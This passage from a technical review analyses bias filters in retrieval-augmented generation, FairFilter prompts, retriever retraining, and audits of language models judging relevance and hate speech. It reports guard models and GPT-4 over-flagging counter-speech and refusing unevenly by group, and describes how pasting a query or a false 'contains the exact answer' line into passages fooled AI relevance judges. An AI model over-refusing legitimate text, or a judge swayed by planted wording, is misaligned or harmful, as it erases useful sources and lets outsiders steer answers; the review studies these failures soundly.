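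How biased a model is before retrieval may also matter. *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), which measured political and gender bias, reports that retrieval made strongly biased Llama and Qwen models less biased because the retriever was more balanced than they were. That would fit GPT-4o mini and GLM-4-Flash, whose scores started high and fell, and Llama 3.2 1B, whose score rose from 2.3%, where it had little room to fall. It can't explain why the two Llama 3 models moved in opposite directions from the same score.

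Llama 3.2 1B went from agreeing with 23 statements to agreeing with as many as 571, but a very small model may simply become more likely to say "yes" to anything after reading some 1,500 tokens of text. Two controls would have settled this: supplying harmless, unrelated passages, and asking about the second sentence of each CrowS-Pairs pair, which makes the same claim about a different group. If agreement rose just as much in either control, prejudice in the passages would not be the cause.

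The missing-word test by Parihar and Cheng gives some reason to suspect this, because a general tendency to say "yes" could not affect its scores. With Wikipedia passages, the gender score of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 fell from 2.11 to 1.66 on that test, whereas in the FairFilter experiments Llama's agreement with statements about gender rose from 11.6% to about 26%.

The link between size and bias also depends on the form of the question. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) correlated bias with parameter count for three kinds of bias on five datasets. When the question asked models to compare groups, 9 of the 15 correlations were significant, and larger models were more biased. When it presented each group in isolation, only one was significant. In *Contextual StereoSet* (2026), a 70-billion-parameter Llama had a stereotype score of 0.61 on one task, and an 8-billion-parameter one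 had 0.37. These figures don't show how retrieval changes bias, but they are a reason not to treat large models as safe in general.

Zhang and colleagues also conclude that the choice of retriever has little effect on fairness, but their results for small models contradict this. Contriever's passages led to higher agreement than BM25's in all six comparisons, by 26 percentage points for Llama 3.2 1B on Wikipedia. BM25 also gave higher answer accuracy for all seven models with both sources. A developer using one of the small models could therefore improve fairness and accuracy by switching from Contriever to BM25, before adding any filter.

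### The two prompts

FairFilter needs no training. For each query it works as follows:

1. The retriever returns three passages.
2. In the bias check, the model reads the query and one passage, and decides whether the passage could introduce bias or unfair treatment into an answer. It returns "True" for a pass and "False" for a fail.
3. A passage that passes goes straight into the final prompt.
4. In the rescue step, the model reads each failed passage again with the query and decides whether it is critical.
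5. The model answers from the passages that passed either check.

The bias prompt defines fairness as avoiding bias, discrimination or unfair treatment based on race, gender, religion, age, nationality, sexual orientation and related matters. The rescue prompt defines a passage as critical if it contains the answer or is highly relevant in providing necessary information.

Passages that pass the bias check are not checked for relevance, so the surveying manual from the invented example would stay in the prompt. The rescue step would probably restore the opinion page for its figures, and its conclusion about women's minds would return with them.

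The bias prompt asks the model to judge how a passage might affect the answer, rather than whether the passage itself is prejudiced, so the verdict depends partly on the query. A history of cooking might pass when the query is about recipes but fail when the query is a remark about what black people eat. The prompt also doesn't tell the model to distinguish a passage that asserts a stereotype from one that quotes it to refute it.

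With three passages, the method takes four to seven model calls per question (three bias checks, up to three relevance checks and the answer), compared with one for plain RAG.

### What happened to accuracy and agreement

The experiments measure accuracy on the CRAG benchmark, whose 4,409 questions cover finance, sport, music, films and general knowledge. Some questions need only a single fact, while others require the model to combine several facts or detect a false premise. Some answers change from day to day, which helps explain why no model got more than 34% right.

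Retrieval's benefit is the accuracy it adds to what the model manages from memory. The share of that benefit left after filtering is

share kept = (accuracy with filter − accuracy without retrieval) ÷ (accuracy with plain RAG − accuracy without retrieval)

Zhang and colleagues don't calculate this share, but it can be calculated from their scores. Each cell in the middle three columns gives answer accuracy, then stereotype agreement, both in percent. Higher accuracy and lower agreement are better.

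| Generator | Passages | No retrieval | Plain RAG | FairFilter | Accuracy gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | Web, BM25 | 11.2 / 2.3 | 16.9 / 40.7 | 14.2 / 5.6 | 53% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Web, Contriever | 11.2 / 2.3 | 11.9 / 57.1 | 11.3 / 4.4 | 14% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Wikipedia, BM25 | 11.2 / 2.3 | 13.5 / 16.7 | 11.2 / 22.6 | 0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Wikipedia, Contriever | 11.2 / 2.3 | 12.1 / 43.1 | 10.2 / 6.0 | None; worse than no retrieval |
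| Mistral 7B | Web, BM25 | 13.2 / 33.5 | 21.7 / 37.4 | 21.6 / 38.4 | 99% |
| Mistral 7B | Web, Contriever | 13.2 / 33.5 | 19.7 / 39.6 | 19.7 / 42.6 | 100% |
| Mistral 7B | Wikipedia, BM25 | 13.2 / 33.5 | 17.1 / 32.0 | 17.1 / 30.8 | 100% |
| Mistral 7B | Wikipedia, Contriever | 13.2 / 33.5 | 16.6 / 35.6 | 16.6 / 36.7 | 100% |
| Llama 3 8B | Web, BM25 | 16.1 / 5.9 | 24.6 / 15.2 | 24.7 / 4.3 | 101% |
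| Llama 3 8B | Web, Contriever | 16.1 / 5.9 | 21.4 / 25.0 | 21.0 / 4.2 | 92% |
| Llama 3 8B | Wikipedia, BM25 | 16.1 / 5.9 | 19.3 / 15.4 | 18.7 / 3.6 | 81% |
| Llama 3 8B | Wikipedia, Contriever | 16.1 / 5.9 | 17.9 / 16.3 | 18.5 / 4.4 | 133% |
| Llama 3 70B | Web, Contriever | 22.4 / 5.9 | 24.4 / 4.7 | 23.7 / 4.9 | 65% |
| GPT-4o mini | Web, Contriever | 26.1 / 29.8 | 31.0 / 22.6 | 31.2 / 25.6 | 104% |
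| GLM-4-Flash | Web, Contriever | 10.2 / 13.2 | 20.0 / 5.7 | 20.1 / 5.7 | 101% |
| GLM-4-Plus | Web, Contriever | 23.4 / 0.5 | 28.5 / 0.1 | 26.8 / 0.0 | 67% |

Filtering succeeded most clearly with Llama 3 8B. With BM25 and web pages, the model agreed with 43 stereotyped statements instead of 152, and its accuracy did not fall. Results were similar in the other three settings, and in all four, agreement ended slightly below the 5.9% that the model scored without retrieval. The 133% in the last of these rows amounts to 0.6 of a percentage point, which could easily be chance. Zhang and colleagues suggest that filtering sometimes raises accuracy by removing redundant text, though neither prompt covers redundancy.

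Llama 3.2 1B became much fairer but less accurate in three settings. With BM25 and web pages, agreement fell from 40.7% to 5.6%, but the model lost almost half of the accuracy that retrieval had added. With BM25 and Wikipedia, the filter made the model worse on both measures, and Zhang and colleagues offer no explanation. The two Contriever percentages mean little because retrieval had added less than one point of accuracy. The accuracy figures suggest that the model rejected many useful passages and then failed to recognise them in the rescue step. The invented error rates used earlier, under which the rescue rule kept nearly every useful passage, seem far too optimistic for a model this small.

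The filter had almost no benefit for Mistral 7B. Agreement rose in three of four settings, including from 39.6% to 42.6% with Contriever and web pages, and accuracy never changed by more than 0.1 points. The most likely reason is that the filter removed very few passages, either because Mistral accepted nearly all of them or because it restored the ones it had rejected. These faults need different fixes, but Zhang and colleagues don't report how many passages Mistral rejected and restored, which would show which one occurred. Mistral also had little room to improve, because it agreed with 33.5% of the statements even without any passages. A filter that removed every passage could have improved its worst score by only six points.

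Among the larger models, retrieval had cut GPT-4o mini's agreement with stereotypes from 29.8% to 22.6%, and filtering the passages raised it to 25.6%, undoing about 40% of the improvement. With filtering, GLM-4-Plus agreed with one fewer statement out of 1,000 and lost a third of its accuracy gain. Zhang and colleagues describe the effect on large models as minimal, probably because their fairness and accuracy had reached a plateau. That explanation is reasonable for GLM-4-Flash, whose scores barely changed, but not for GPT-4o mini, which still agreed with about a quarter of the stereotypes.

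### Why these results don't test the trade-off

Zhang and colleagues present FairFilter as a way to ease the conflict between fairness and accuracy. On a chart of the two measures, it looks better than plain RAG for the Llama models. But the accuracy and fairness scores come from separate sets of queries, so no single query put the two in conflict.

Questions about a film's release date or a company's share price rarely retrieve prejudiced text, so the bias check should pass almost every passage and accuracy should stay the same. A model doesn't need to look anything up to reject the claim that black people never tell the truth, so the filter can delete every passage without losing a useful fact. FairFilter can therefore do well on both sets without ever having to handle a passage like the opinion page.

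A much cruder system makes the point. Suppose it retrieves passages for factual questions, and retrieves nothing when a user asks whether it agrees with an opinion. It has no bias check and no rescue step. Its scores follow directly from the published ones, here for BM25 and web pages, again with accuracy first and agreement second:

| Generator | Plain RAG | FairFilter | Retrieve for factual questions only |
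|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.9 / 40.7 | 14.2 / 5.6 | 16.9 / 2.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 21.7 / 37.4 | 21.6 / 38.4 | 21.7 / 33.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 24.6 / 15.2 | 24.7 / 4.3 | 24.6 / 5.9 |

The crude system beats FairFilter on both measures for two models and comes close for the third. It also takes less computation, since it makes only one decision per query. It would be useless for questions that are both factual and sensitive, such as why few women took computing degrees. But neither test set was built to contain such questions, so the scores don't measure whether FairFilter handles them better.

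FairFilter may have got its best results in much the same way, by leaving the model with no passages to read. Without the filter, Llama 3 8B's agreement varied from 15.2% to 25.0% depending on the retriever and source. With the filter, all four scores fell between 3.6% and 4.4%. On statements about age, the unfiltered scores ranged from 22% to 48%, while every filtered score was 12.7% (8 of 63 statements). If many passages had survived, different retrievers and sources should have produced more varied answers. This is an inference from the scores, and a count of surviving passages could confirm or refute it.

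The one case that Zhang and colleagues print in detail fits the pattern. The statement is "Betty, obviously black, loved the soul food at her rap-loving, black family cookouts." Plain RAG retrieved an article that drew on first-hand accounts by former slaves to trace soul food to the cooking of slave cabins. The model agreed with the statement, reasoning that soul food is important to African Americans and so Betty was probably black. After FairFilter removed all the passages, the model rejected the statement as a stereotype.

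The article is a piece of history that happened to encourage a bad inference, and it isn't prejudiced by any ordinary standard. The prompt allows the model to reject it, since it asks about the effect on the answer, but the case doesn't show that the filter recognises biased text. A loaded query may cause the model to reject any passage paired with it. One could test for this by pairing the CrowS-Pairs statements with unrelated passages, such as ones about geology, and counting how many the model rejects. The statement is also an odd test item, because it says outright that Betty is black and expresses no clear opinion to agree with.

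The Llama 3 8B result still has value. With the same prompts, the model apparently kept most passages for factual questions and removed them for loaded statements, without being told which kind of query it had. This ability to sort queries would help a chatbot that receives both kinds, but it is different from removing prejudice while keeping the facts beside it.

### What the rescue step adds, and how many passages to retrieve

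Zhang and colleagues also ran FairFilter without the rescue step, so every passage that failed the bias check stayed out. This comparison should show whether the second prompt is worth running. They published it only as points on a chart, without numbers, and don't say in their discussion how much accuracy the step recovered or how much agreement it added.

The separate test sets would limit the comparison in any case. On questions about films and share prices, a perfect bias check would reject almost no passages, leaving almost none to restore. On the stereotyped statements, few passages are critical, so a good relevance check would restore almost none. The restoring step can therefore improve accuracy in this experiment mainly by bringing back passages that the bias check wrongly rejected. The experiment barely tests the step's intended use, which is to restore biased passages that the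 answer depends on, and it can't measure how much prejudice returns with them.

The researchers also tested Llama 3 8B with Contriever retrieving 3, 5 or 10 passages. Agreement with stereotypes tended to rise with the number of passages, which they attribute to more biased material reaching the model. FairFilter substantially lowered agreement at all three settings and kept accuracy at about the level of plain RAG. Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala, by contrast, found that bias on BBQ levelled off or fell beyond five passages. The results may differ because the studies measure bias differently. A longer prompt could make a small model more inclined to agree without making it pick stereotyped answers more often.

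The cost of the filter grows with the number of passages. At 10 passages FairFilter needs between 11 and 21 model calls per question.

### FairFT: retraining the retriever instead

Zhang and colleagues compared FairFilter with another of their methods, FairFT. FairFT trains the retriever to find passages that lead the language model to fair answers, without changing the model itself.

For each training query, the retriever fetches 20 passages, and FairFT turns their similarity scores s into shares that add up to 1:

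R(d) = exp(s(d, q) ÷ 0.1) ÷ the sum of the same term over all 20 passages

It then gives the language model each passage separately and records the probability that the model produces the expected fair answer. A matching formula turns those probabilities into shares as well:

F(d) = exp(P(fair answer | q, d) ÷ 0.1) ÷ the sum of the same term over all 20 passages

Training adjusts the retriever to reduce the distance between the two sets of shares, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when they match:

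loss = Σ R(d) × log(R(d) ÷ F(d))

For example, if there are just two passages, with similarities of 0.8 and 0.7, the retriever's shares are 73% and 27%. If the model gives the fair answer with probability 0.2 after the first passage and 0.6 after the second, the target shares are 2% and 98%. The loss is about 2.4, and training pushes the retriever towards the second passage.

Zhang and colleagues took the training queries from StereoSet, another collection of stereotypes, to keep the CrowS-Pairs statements out of training. They trained one version of the retriever for each model, using that model's own probabilities (FairFT-Self). They also tested the other models with the retriever trained for Llama 3.2 1B (FairFT-1B). Only Contriever can be trained this way, because BM25 has no weights to train. The table again gives accuracy and then agreement, and its last column shows results for unmodified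 BM25.

| Generator | Source | Contriever, untrained | FairFT-Self | FairFT-1B | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | Web | 11.9 / 57.1 | 11.8 / 24.2 | Same as Self | 16.9 / 40.7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Wikipedia | 12.1 / 43.1 | 11.8 / 39.9 | Same as Self | 13.5 / 16.7 |
| Mistral 7B | Web | 19.7 / 39.6 | 19.5 / 38.6 | 19.5 / 37.5 | 21.7 / 37.4 |
| Mistral 7B | Wikipedia | 16.6 / 35.6 | 16.6 / 34.6 | 16.4 / 38.1 | 17.1 / 32.0 |
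| Llama 3 8B | Web | 21.4 / 25.0 | 21.5 / 24.7 | 21.5 / 22.0 | 24.6 / 15.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | Wikipedia | 17.9 / 16.3 | 17.8 / 15.0 | 18.1 / 14.0 | 19.3 / 15.4 |

FairFT's gains are small except for Llama 3.2 1B on web pages, where agreement fell by more than half. FairFilter reduced agreement far more for both small Llama models, while FairFT did better for Mistral in three of four comparisons. FairFT's advantages are that it hardly affects accuracy and adds no model calls after training. However, in four of the six rows, untrained BM25 was both more accurate and fairer than either version of FairFT, though the margin was tiny for Mistral on web pages.

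The Betty example shows how FairFT can work. The retrained retriever found an article about racial bias in crime reporting, and the model then labeled the statement a stereotype. The retriever seems to have learned to fetch text about prejudice, which prompts the model to identify stereotypes. This is nearly the opposite of filtering, because a bias check that reacts to any mention of racism might have removed the article.

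Park, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Topic-Level Fairness in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, identify a limit to FairFT's training signal. Their queries name one man and one woman and ask which fits a description. The correct answer is "Both", and the system is unfair if its wrong answers name one sex more often than the other. A passage that makes "Both" more likely doesn't show whether the system has been favouring men or women, so the retriever can't learn from the probability of the fair answer which way to correct. FairFT suits questions where the prejudiced and fair answers are direct opposites, as when a model accepts or rejects a stereotype.

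### Newer models, and a test that would settle more

Zhang and colleagues ran the FairFilter experiments on models that are now old. They released their code, but no independent group seems to have published a replication or a test on a model from 2026. Park and colleagues still cited the work as a preprint in October 2026.

Rerunning the experiment on current models might not reveal much. GLM-4-Plus already agreed with only 5 of the 1,000 statements without retrieval and at most one when it had passages to read, which leaves a filter nothing to improve. Low agreement wouldn't prove the models free of stereotypes, though. In *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026), Kumar, Gupta and colleagues at the AI security company Enkrypt AI tested seven recent models on seven kinds of task and found that the measured bias varied greatly with the task. When asked to fill a blank with a racial group, the models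 refused 13.6% of the time if the description was negative but only 3.4% if it was flattering. When they did answer, they almost always made the stereotyped choice. Asking models outright whether they agree with a stereotype could easily miss this kind of bias.

Surrounding text still influences newer models, too. In *Contextual StereoSet*, Grok 4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash all made significantly more stereotyped choices when the prompt set the scene in 1990. The prompts used a short framing, not a retrieved passage, but the result makes it plausible that an old or prejudiced passage could have a similar effect even on a model that rejects every CrowS-Pairs statement.

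A more informative experiment would measure fairness and accuracy on the same queries, as Park and colleagues do, because it would show whether a method becomes fairer by giving more wrong answers. In their design, a reply that names only the man is wrong and also counts towards a disparity in favour of men. They retrained a reranker separately for each topic, and on one set of questions the average disparity fell from 0.0169 to 0.0083 while accuracy stayed at about 55%.

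Their questions wouldn't be enough to test FairFilter, because the passages are mostly biographies, which give a bias check little to reject. A proper test needs factual questions whose answers appear in prejudiced passages. For half of the questions, a second, neutral passage would contain the same facts. A good filter should drop the prejudiced passage when a neutral one is available, and the rescue step should restore it when there is no neutral one. FairFilter checks each passage separately, so it can't distinguish these two cases.

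## Audits of the model as a judge of relevance and bias

The FairFilter experiments scored final answers but did not report whether the model's judgments of the passages were correct. Other researchers have checked such judgments against human labels. On relevance, the best models agree with people about as well as people agree with each other, though most models label too many passages relevant. Models are worse at judging bias, and they make more mistakes on text about some groups than others.

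### How often relevance verdicts match human labels

Alaofi, Scholer and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant*, tested nine models from four companies on 4,222 passages. Seven search systems had ranked these passages in their top ten for 129 queries, so they were the kind of text a RAG filter screens. Judges at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had graded each passage from 0 to 3. About a third had a grade of 2 or 3, meaning they contained at least part of an answer.

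Each model graded the passages with three prompts. The basic prompt only described the scale, another asked for an explanation as well, and the third told the model to imagine that it was writing a report. The developer of a filter needs to know how many relevant passages a model accepts and how many others it lets in. Both rates follow, approximately, from the figures that Alaofi and colleagues published:

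| Judge | Prompt | Relevant passages accepted | Other passages accepted | Verdicts that match NIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Basic | 67% | 15% | 79% |
| GPT-4 | Basic | 90% | 35% | 73% |
| GPT-4 | With explanation | 64% | 15% | 78% |
| Claude 3 Opus | Basic | 90% | 47% | 66% |
| Llama 3 70B | Basic | 93% | 48% | 66% |
| Command-R+ | Basic | 99% | 77% | 49% |

The last column flatters some judges. Two thirds of the passages were not relevant, so a judge that rejected everything would match NIST 67% of the time, more often than Llama did. Researchers therefore usually report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

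κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

GPT-4o matched NIST on 79% of passages. Given how often each said yes, they would match on 56% by chance, so GPT-4o's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is about 0.52. Llama's is about 0.38, and a judge that rejected everything would score zero. GPT-4o's agreement with NIST was comparable to the best agreement between people in earlier studies, although those studies used other collections.

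The theory above assumed a relevance check that accepts 90% of useful passages and 10% of useless ones. No model in the table did that well on both. In the ten-passage example, Llama's rates would make the rescue rule keep 2.1 of the three biased passages instead of 1.5, because the relevance check would restore nearly half of the useless ones that the bias check had caught.

Asking GPT-4 for an explanation mostly made it stricter. It accepted fewer irrelevant passages but also rejected a quarter of the relevant ones. A developer who rewords a relevance prompt may therefore make the model stricter or more lenient without noticing.

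### Passages that only repeat the question

Alaofi and colleagues read the disagreements and noticed that wrongly accepted passages often repeated the query's words without answering it. The passages that GPT-4o wrongly accepted contained 81% of the query's words on average, compared with 71% for those it correctly rejected.

One audit tested whether the query's words alone could affect a relevance grade. It used passages of random English words with the query inserted, either whole or one word at a time. The passages were nonsense, so the correct grade was always zero. With the basic prompt, GPT-4 graded about 26% of them perfectly relevant. GPT-4o made this error much less often.

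They also added the query to real passages that both NIST and the model had graded irrelevant. The models wrongly graded these passages as relevant more often, but GPT-4 usually raised the grade only to 1, which means the text is related but doesn't answer the question. A filter that keeps only grades 2 and 3 would still drop those passages. A yes/no prompt has no intermediate grade, so it could easily let through a passage like the invented surveying manual, which shares the words "computing degrees" with the question.

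The weakness matters most where outsiders can write the passages, since anyone can paste a likely question into a web page. Alaofi and colleagues also tried a cruder trick, adding a sentence at the top of each passage that claimed it was dedicated to the query and contained the exact answer. This worked less well, and every large model except Command-R+ still gave the random passages a zero.

Agreement scores alone would have hidden much of this. The basic prompt did well on agreement with NIST and badly on the keyword tests.

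### Two-stage prompts and newer models

Splitting the relevance judgment into stages can improve it. In *Multi-stage Large Language Model Pipelines Can Outperform GPT-4o in Relevance Assessment*, Schnabel, Trippas and colleagues (2025) first asked a model whether a passage had anything to do with the query, and asked for a finer grade only if the model said yes. They measured agreement with NIST labels from 2023 on the full scale using Krippendorff's alpha, which penalises large errors more than small ones.

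| Model | Prompt | Agreement on the full scale (alpha) | Agreement on yes or no (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Single | 0.359 | 0.400 |
| GPT-4o mini | Two stages | 0.425 | 0.439 |
| GPT-4o | Single | 0.408 | 0.453 |
| GPT-4o | Two stages | 0.452 | 0.429 |

With two stages, the small model outperformed GPT-4o's single prompt on the full relevance scale, at $0.21 per million input tokens instead of $5.00. But a filter uses only yes-or-no judgments, and for those, using two stages helped the small model and slightly hurt the large one. The first stage also accepts any passage on the topic, whether or not it is useful.

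Errors in the human labels may explain some of the apparent leniency of strong models. In *Why Large Language Models can Secretly Outperform Embedding Similarity in Information Retrieval*, Benescu and de Jong (2026) had GPT-5.1 grade passages from a 2019 test. Its average grade was 1.03, or 1.23 when it reasoned first, compared with 0.79 from people.

With reasoning, GPT-5.1 called 94 passages perfectly relevant that people had called irrelevant. Benescu and de Jong reread them and concluded that the human labels were wrong for 89. One rejected passage clearly answered its query, which asked how a McDouble differs from a double cheeseburger, by saying that the McDouble has one slice of cheese instead of two. Other decisions look generous to the model. For the query "example of monotonic function", they sided with the model on a passage about election results in which a proportion had "grown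 steadily and monotonically". They also knew which grade the model had given, so a blind regrading would be more convincing. They recommend having trained annotators compare the two sets of labels.

Their tests exposed a more basic problem with small judges. Llama 3.2 1B failed to return a bare number for 8,312 of 9,260 passages. In the example they print, it repeated part of the instructions and then gave a score. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also failed on most passages, in the printed example because it explained its reasoning, so these failures don't always come from misunderstanding the task. A filter needs a rule for replies that can't be parsed. If it drops those passages, it loses evidence whenever the judge's answer is "yes" but badly formatted. This may be one reason for FairFilter's poor accuracy with the same one-billion-parameter model.

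### Quoting a prejudice to refute it

In *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, Gligorić and colleagues tested how often models confuse use and mention. They paired texts that made hateful or false claims with replies that disputed them. For example, a post asserts that Jews are born greedy, and the reply traces the charge to medieval stereotypes. The replies reused an average of 3.4 consecutive words from the text they answered.

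When asked whether a text used hateful language or only mentioned it, GPT-4 mistook 20% of the mentions for uses and 4% of the uses for mentions. When asked instead whether the text was hate speech, it wrongly flagged 8.9% of the replies, compared with 11.1% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 20% for the toxicity score from Perspective, an older moderation tool. Across hate speech and misinformation, GPT-4 was more likely to flag replies in which it had confused use with mention, flagging 15.8% of those and 4.5% of the rest.

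GPT-4's error rate varied with the group being defended. It wrongly flagged 12.2% of replies defending Jewish people and 9.1% of those defending people of colour, but only 1.2% of those defending women. Quotation marks seemed to increase the error rate, even though they usually show that a writer is repeating someone else's words. Among replies to misinformation, GPT-4 wrongly flagged 25% of those with quotation marks and 10% of those without, although few replies had any.

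A better prompt removed most of the errors. It included a definition of the distinction, a statement that mentioning hateful language does not make a text hateful, examples, and an instruction to think step by step. The share of replies that GPT-4 flagged as hate fell from 8.9% to 1.6%, while the share of real hate speech it caught fell only from 80% to 78%. Adding similar guidance to FairFilter's bias prompt would be an easy improvement to test.

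GPT-4 is an old model, but the problem persists in recent guard models, which are language models trained to label text as safe or unsafe. In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) tested three of them on HateCheck, a set of short sentences, and on its versions in ten other languages. The harmless sentences resemble hate speech and include counter-speech, negated insults and friendly mentions of minorities. The hateful ones contain no slurs or swearing.

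| Guard model | Harmless flagged, English | Hate missed, English | Harmless flagged, Arabic | Hate missed, Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6 billion parameters | 41% | 15% | 43% | 50% |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion | 26% | 9% | 29% | 63% |
| PolyGuard, 7 billion | 61% | 1% | 69% | 16% |

The smallest model flagged about 65% of the counter-speech. All three models are built to screen requests to a chatbot, not for this task, and all three researchers have ties to a company that develops moderation systems. However, native speakers told the same English sentences apart almost perfectly, so a flawed test is unlikely to explain the result.

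### Whose texts get flagged

Researchers first documented this kind of error in older software. According to Sabadin and colleagues, Sap and colleagues showed in 2019 that classifiers trained on common hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English as offensive as they were other tweets. The people who labelled the training data were partly responsible. Annotators called fewer of the tweets in African American English offensive when Sap's team told them which dialect a tweet was probably in.

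Word lists made similar mistakes with web text. Dodge and colleagues found in 2021 that a list of sexual terms used to clean training data also removed sex education and harmless writing by and about gay people (recounted in Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*). In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) found that one such list removed 4.2% of sentences naming real Western women and 2.3% of those naming real Western men. Two other filters, which kept only text resembling Wikipedia or popular web pages, removed more of the sentences about men than of those about women.

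*How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) found that a widely used toxicity classifier still scored African American English 1.8 times as toxic as standard American English on average. The classifier is not the kind of language model a RAG system would use as a judge.

The nearest evidence on language models concerns reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves with pride or affection. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, gave eight systems 300 social media posts containing one of three slurs. At least five members of the relevant community had labelled each post. The systems agreed poorly with these labels, with kappas between −0.10 and 0.30, and agreed least on the slur that Black communities have reclaimed. One guard model, WildGuard, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful.

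Chance and Chang also tried adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt. This helped GPT-4o and Gemma 2 but made Llama 3 less accurate. The models used the definitions' wording in their explanations whichever verdict they reached. Definitions may therefore work better for quotation, where the text usually shows that the writer disagrees, than for reclaimed slurs, where the meaning depends on who is speaking.

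Stranisci and colleagues tested three guard models, each with about 8 billion parameters, on sentences from the web. These are the shares they flagged among sentences that at least one older filter had already flagged:

| Guard model | Sentences mentioning cisgender people | Sentences mentioning transgender people |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 21.5% | 38.1% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% |

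Two linguistics students reviewed 500 sentences and would have kept 91.3% of those that a guard model had flagged. One was a line from a film review about a drag queen modelled on the activist Sylvia Rivera. The sample deliberately included many sentences on which the systems disagreed, so 91.3% overstates the error rate on ordinary text. The guard models labelled only 1.5% to 4.2% of the sentences that no older filter had flagged as "unsafe".

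Llama Guard flagged 95.9% of the sentences that mentioned Central Americans. This is the most dramatic figure in the audit, but it probably has little to do with prejudice. A list of sexual terms flagged 99.3% of the same sentences, while a classifier for abusive language flagged 0.4%. Much of this text may well be pornography, in which case Llama Guard was flagging sexual content rather than nationality.

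A cleaner test holds the sentence fixed and changes only the group it names. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026) did this in *When to Invoke* with sentences such as "… should not be allowed to live here", asking models for the probability that each was hateful. On one dataset, GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores for the same sentence had an average variance of about 0.11 across groups, or a standard deviation of about a third of the scale. This is a very large difference, though some difference can be reasonable because a sentence may echo a real history of abuse against one group and not another.

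Ren and colleagues' remedy cut the variance to about 0.00007, but this is almost no evidence of better judgment. Their prompt shows the model all the versions together, tells it to score them nearly equally, and asks it to add offsets of −0.01, 0 and +0.01 in turn. The variance of those three offsets is 0.000067. They did not measure accuracy, so a model that gave every sentence the same score would have done even better, with a variance of zero.

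A model can also treat groups unevenly by refusing to judge some passages. Im, Yuan and Färber (2026), in *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, asked nine models to rewrite hate speech in inoffensive terms. The models refused more often when the text attacked a nationality, a religion or a political ideology. A filter that counted refusals as rejections might discard more passages on those subjects.

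### What a RAG system could lose

These errors matter much more for questions about discrimination than for questions about share prices, because the best sources on discrimination often repeat the language they describe. Victims quote what someone said to them, historians reprint propaganda, and researchers list the stereotypes they tested.

Suppose a retriever returns three passages that each quote a prejudice to refute it, and the bias check's errors on them are independent. With GPT-4's error rates for counter-speech, the check would drop at least one of the three 32% of the time if they concerned Jewish people and 3.5% of the time if they concerned women. The smallest Qwen3Guard model, which flags about 65% of counter-speech, would drop all three 27% of the time.

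The system would then answer from what it learned in training, which may include little on the same subjects if developers used similar filters to clean the training data. Stranisci and colleagues describe this removal, before training and again during use, as a form of erasure.

If the relevance check accepts 90% of useful passages and its errors are independent of the bias check's, a rescue step cuts the chance of losing useful counter-speech from 65% to 6.5%. In these cases the step corrects the bias check's mistakes without readmitting any prejudice, which may be a better argument for it than its original purpose.

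No published study seems to have measured this loss inside a RAG system. The audits used isolated sentences and short posts. A passage of several hundred words gives the judge more context, but also more words that could trigger a rejection. Researchers could test for the loss directly by asking comparable factual questions about different groups, counting the passages the filter rejects for each group, and comparing answer accuracy with and without the filter. FairFilter reports only a single accuracy figure, which can't show differences between groups.

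### When one model both judges and answers

For relevance, self-filtering has an advantage, because a separate judge has no direct way of telling what the generator already knows.

For bias, using the same model to screen passages and to answer is riskier, because it may miss exactly the biases it shares. Suppose a bias check misses 20% of biased passages, and 20% of biased passages would sway the generator. If the two are independent, only 4% of biased passages both get through and affect the answer. If the missed passages are the same ones that sway the generator, the figure is 20%, the same as with no filter. FairFilter's failure on Mistral 7B, which agreed with a third of the stereotypes before it read any passages, is consistent with this.

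No published experiment seems to have isolated the effect of using the same model as both judge and generator. One could take two models of similar ability and test all four pairings of judge and generator. If the same-model pairings produced more biased answers than the mixed ones, shared errors would be the likely reason.

The indirect evidence suggests that switching to a different judge does not necessarily improve screening. Repeated query words misled models from several companies, so swapping one for another may not fix that weakness. Chance and Chang found that systems built for moderation did no better overall than general-purpose models. Asking the same judge again may help even less. In their tests, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 gave the same explanation on all three runs, so a vote among those runs would not have changed the result.

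A larger judge usually helps, but not always. In English, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard flagged less harmless text and missed less hate than the smaller version. In Arabic, it flagged less harmless text but missed more hate. Schnabel and colleagues had a second model recheck only the passages that the first had accepted. A second judge used this way can remove passages but can't restore any that the first wrongly dropped. When GPT-4o rechecked GPT-4o mini's choices, yes/no agreement with people stayed at 0.400. When GPT-4o mini rechecked GPT-4o's choices, agreement rose from 0.453 to 0.462.

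Cost also weakens the case for a larger judge. The judge has to read every passage that the generator would have read, and since most answers are short, reading accounts for much of the expense. A developer who can afford a larger model as the judge could often afford to use it to write the answer. The exception is a bias check that ignores the query, because a developer can run it once on the whole collection and store the verdicts, which makes even an expensive judge affordable. FairFilter's check reads the query with each passage, so its verdicts can't be reused for other queries.

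## Experiments that reorder passages or combine answers instead of deleting

Several research teams have left the collection intact and changed which passages come first, how many concern each demographic group, or how the system combines several answers. Most of these methods target disparities between groups, which deleting passages can do little to reduce. For example, a system may name men four times out of five because the retriever keeps finding biographies of men. A bias check would have nothing to reject, because no single biography is prejudiced.

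### Biasing the retriever the other way

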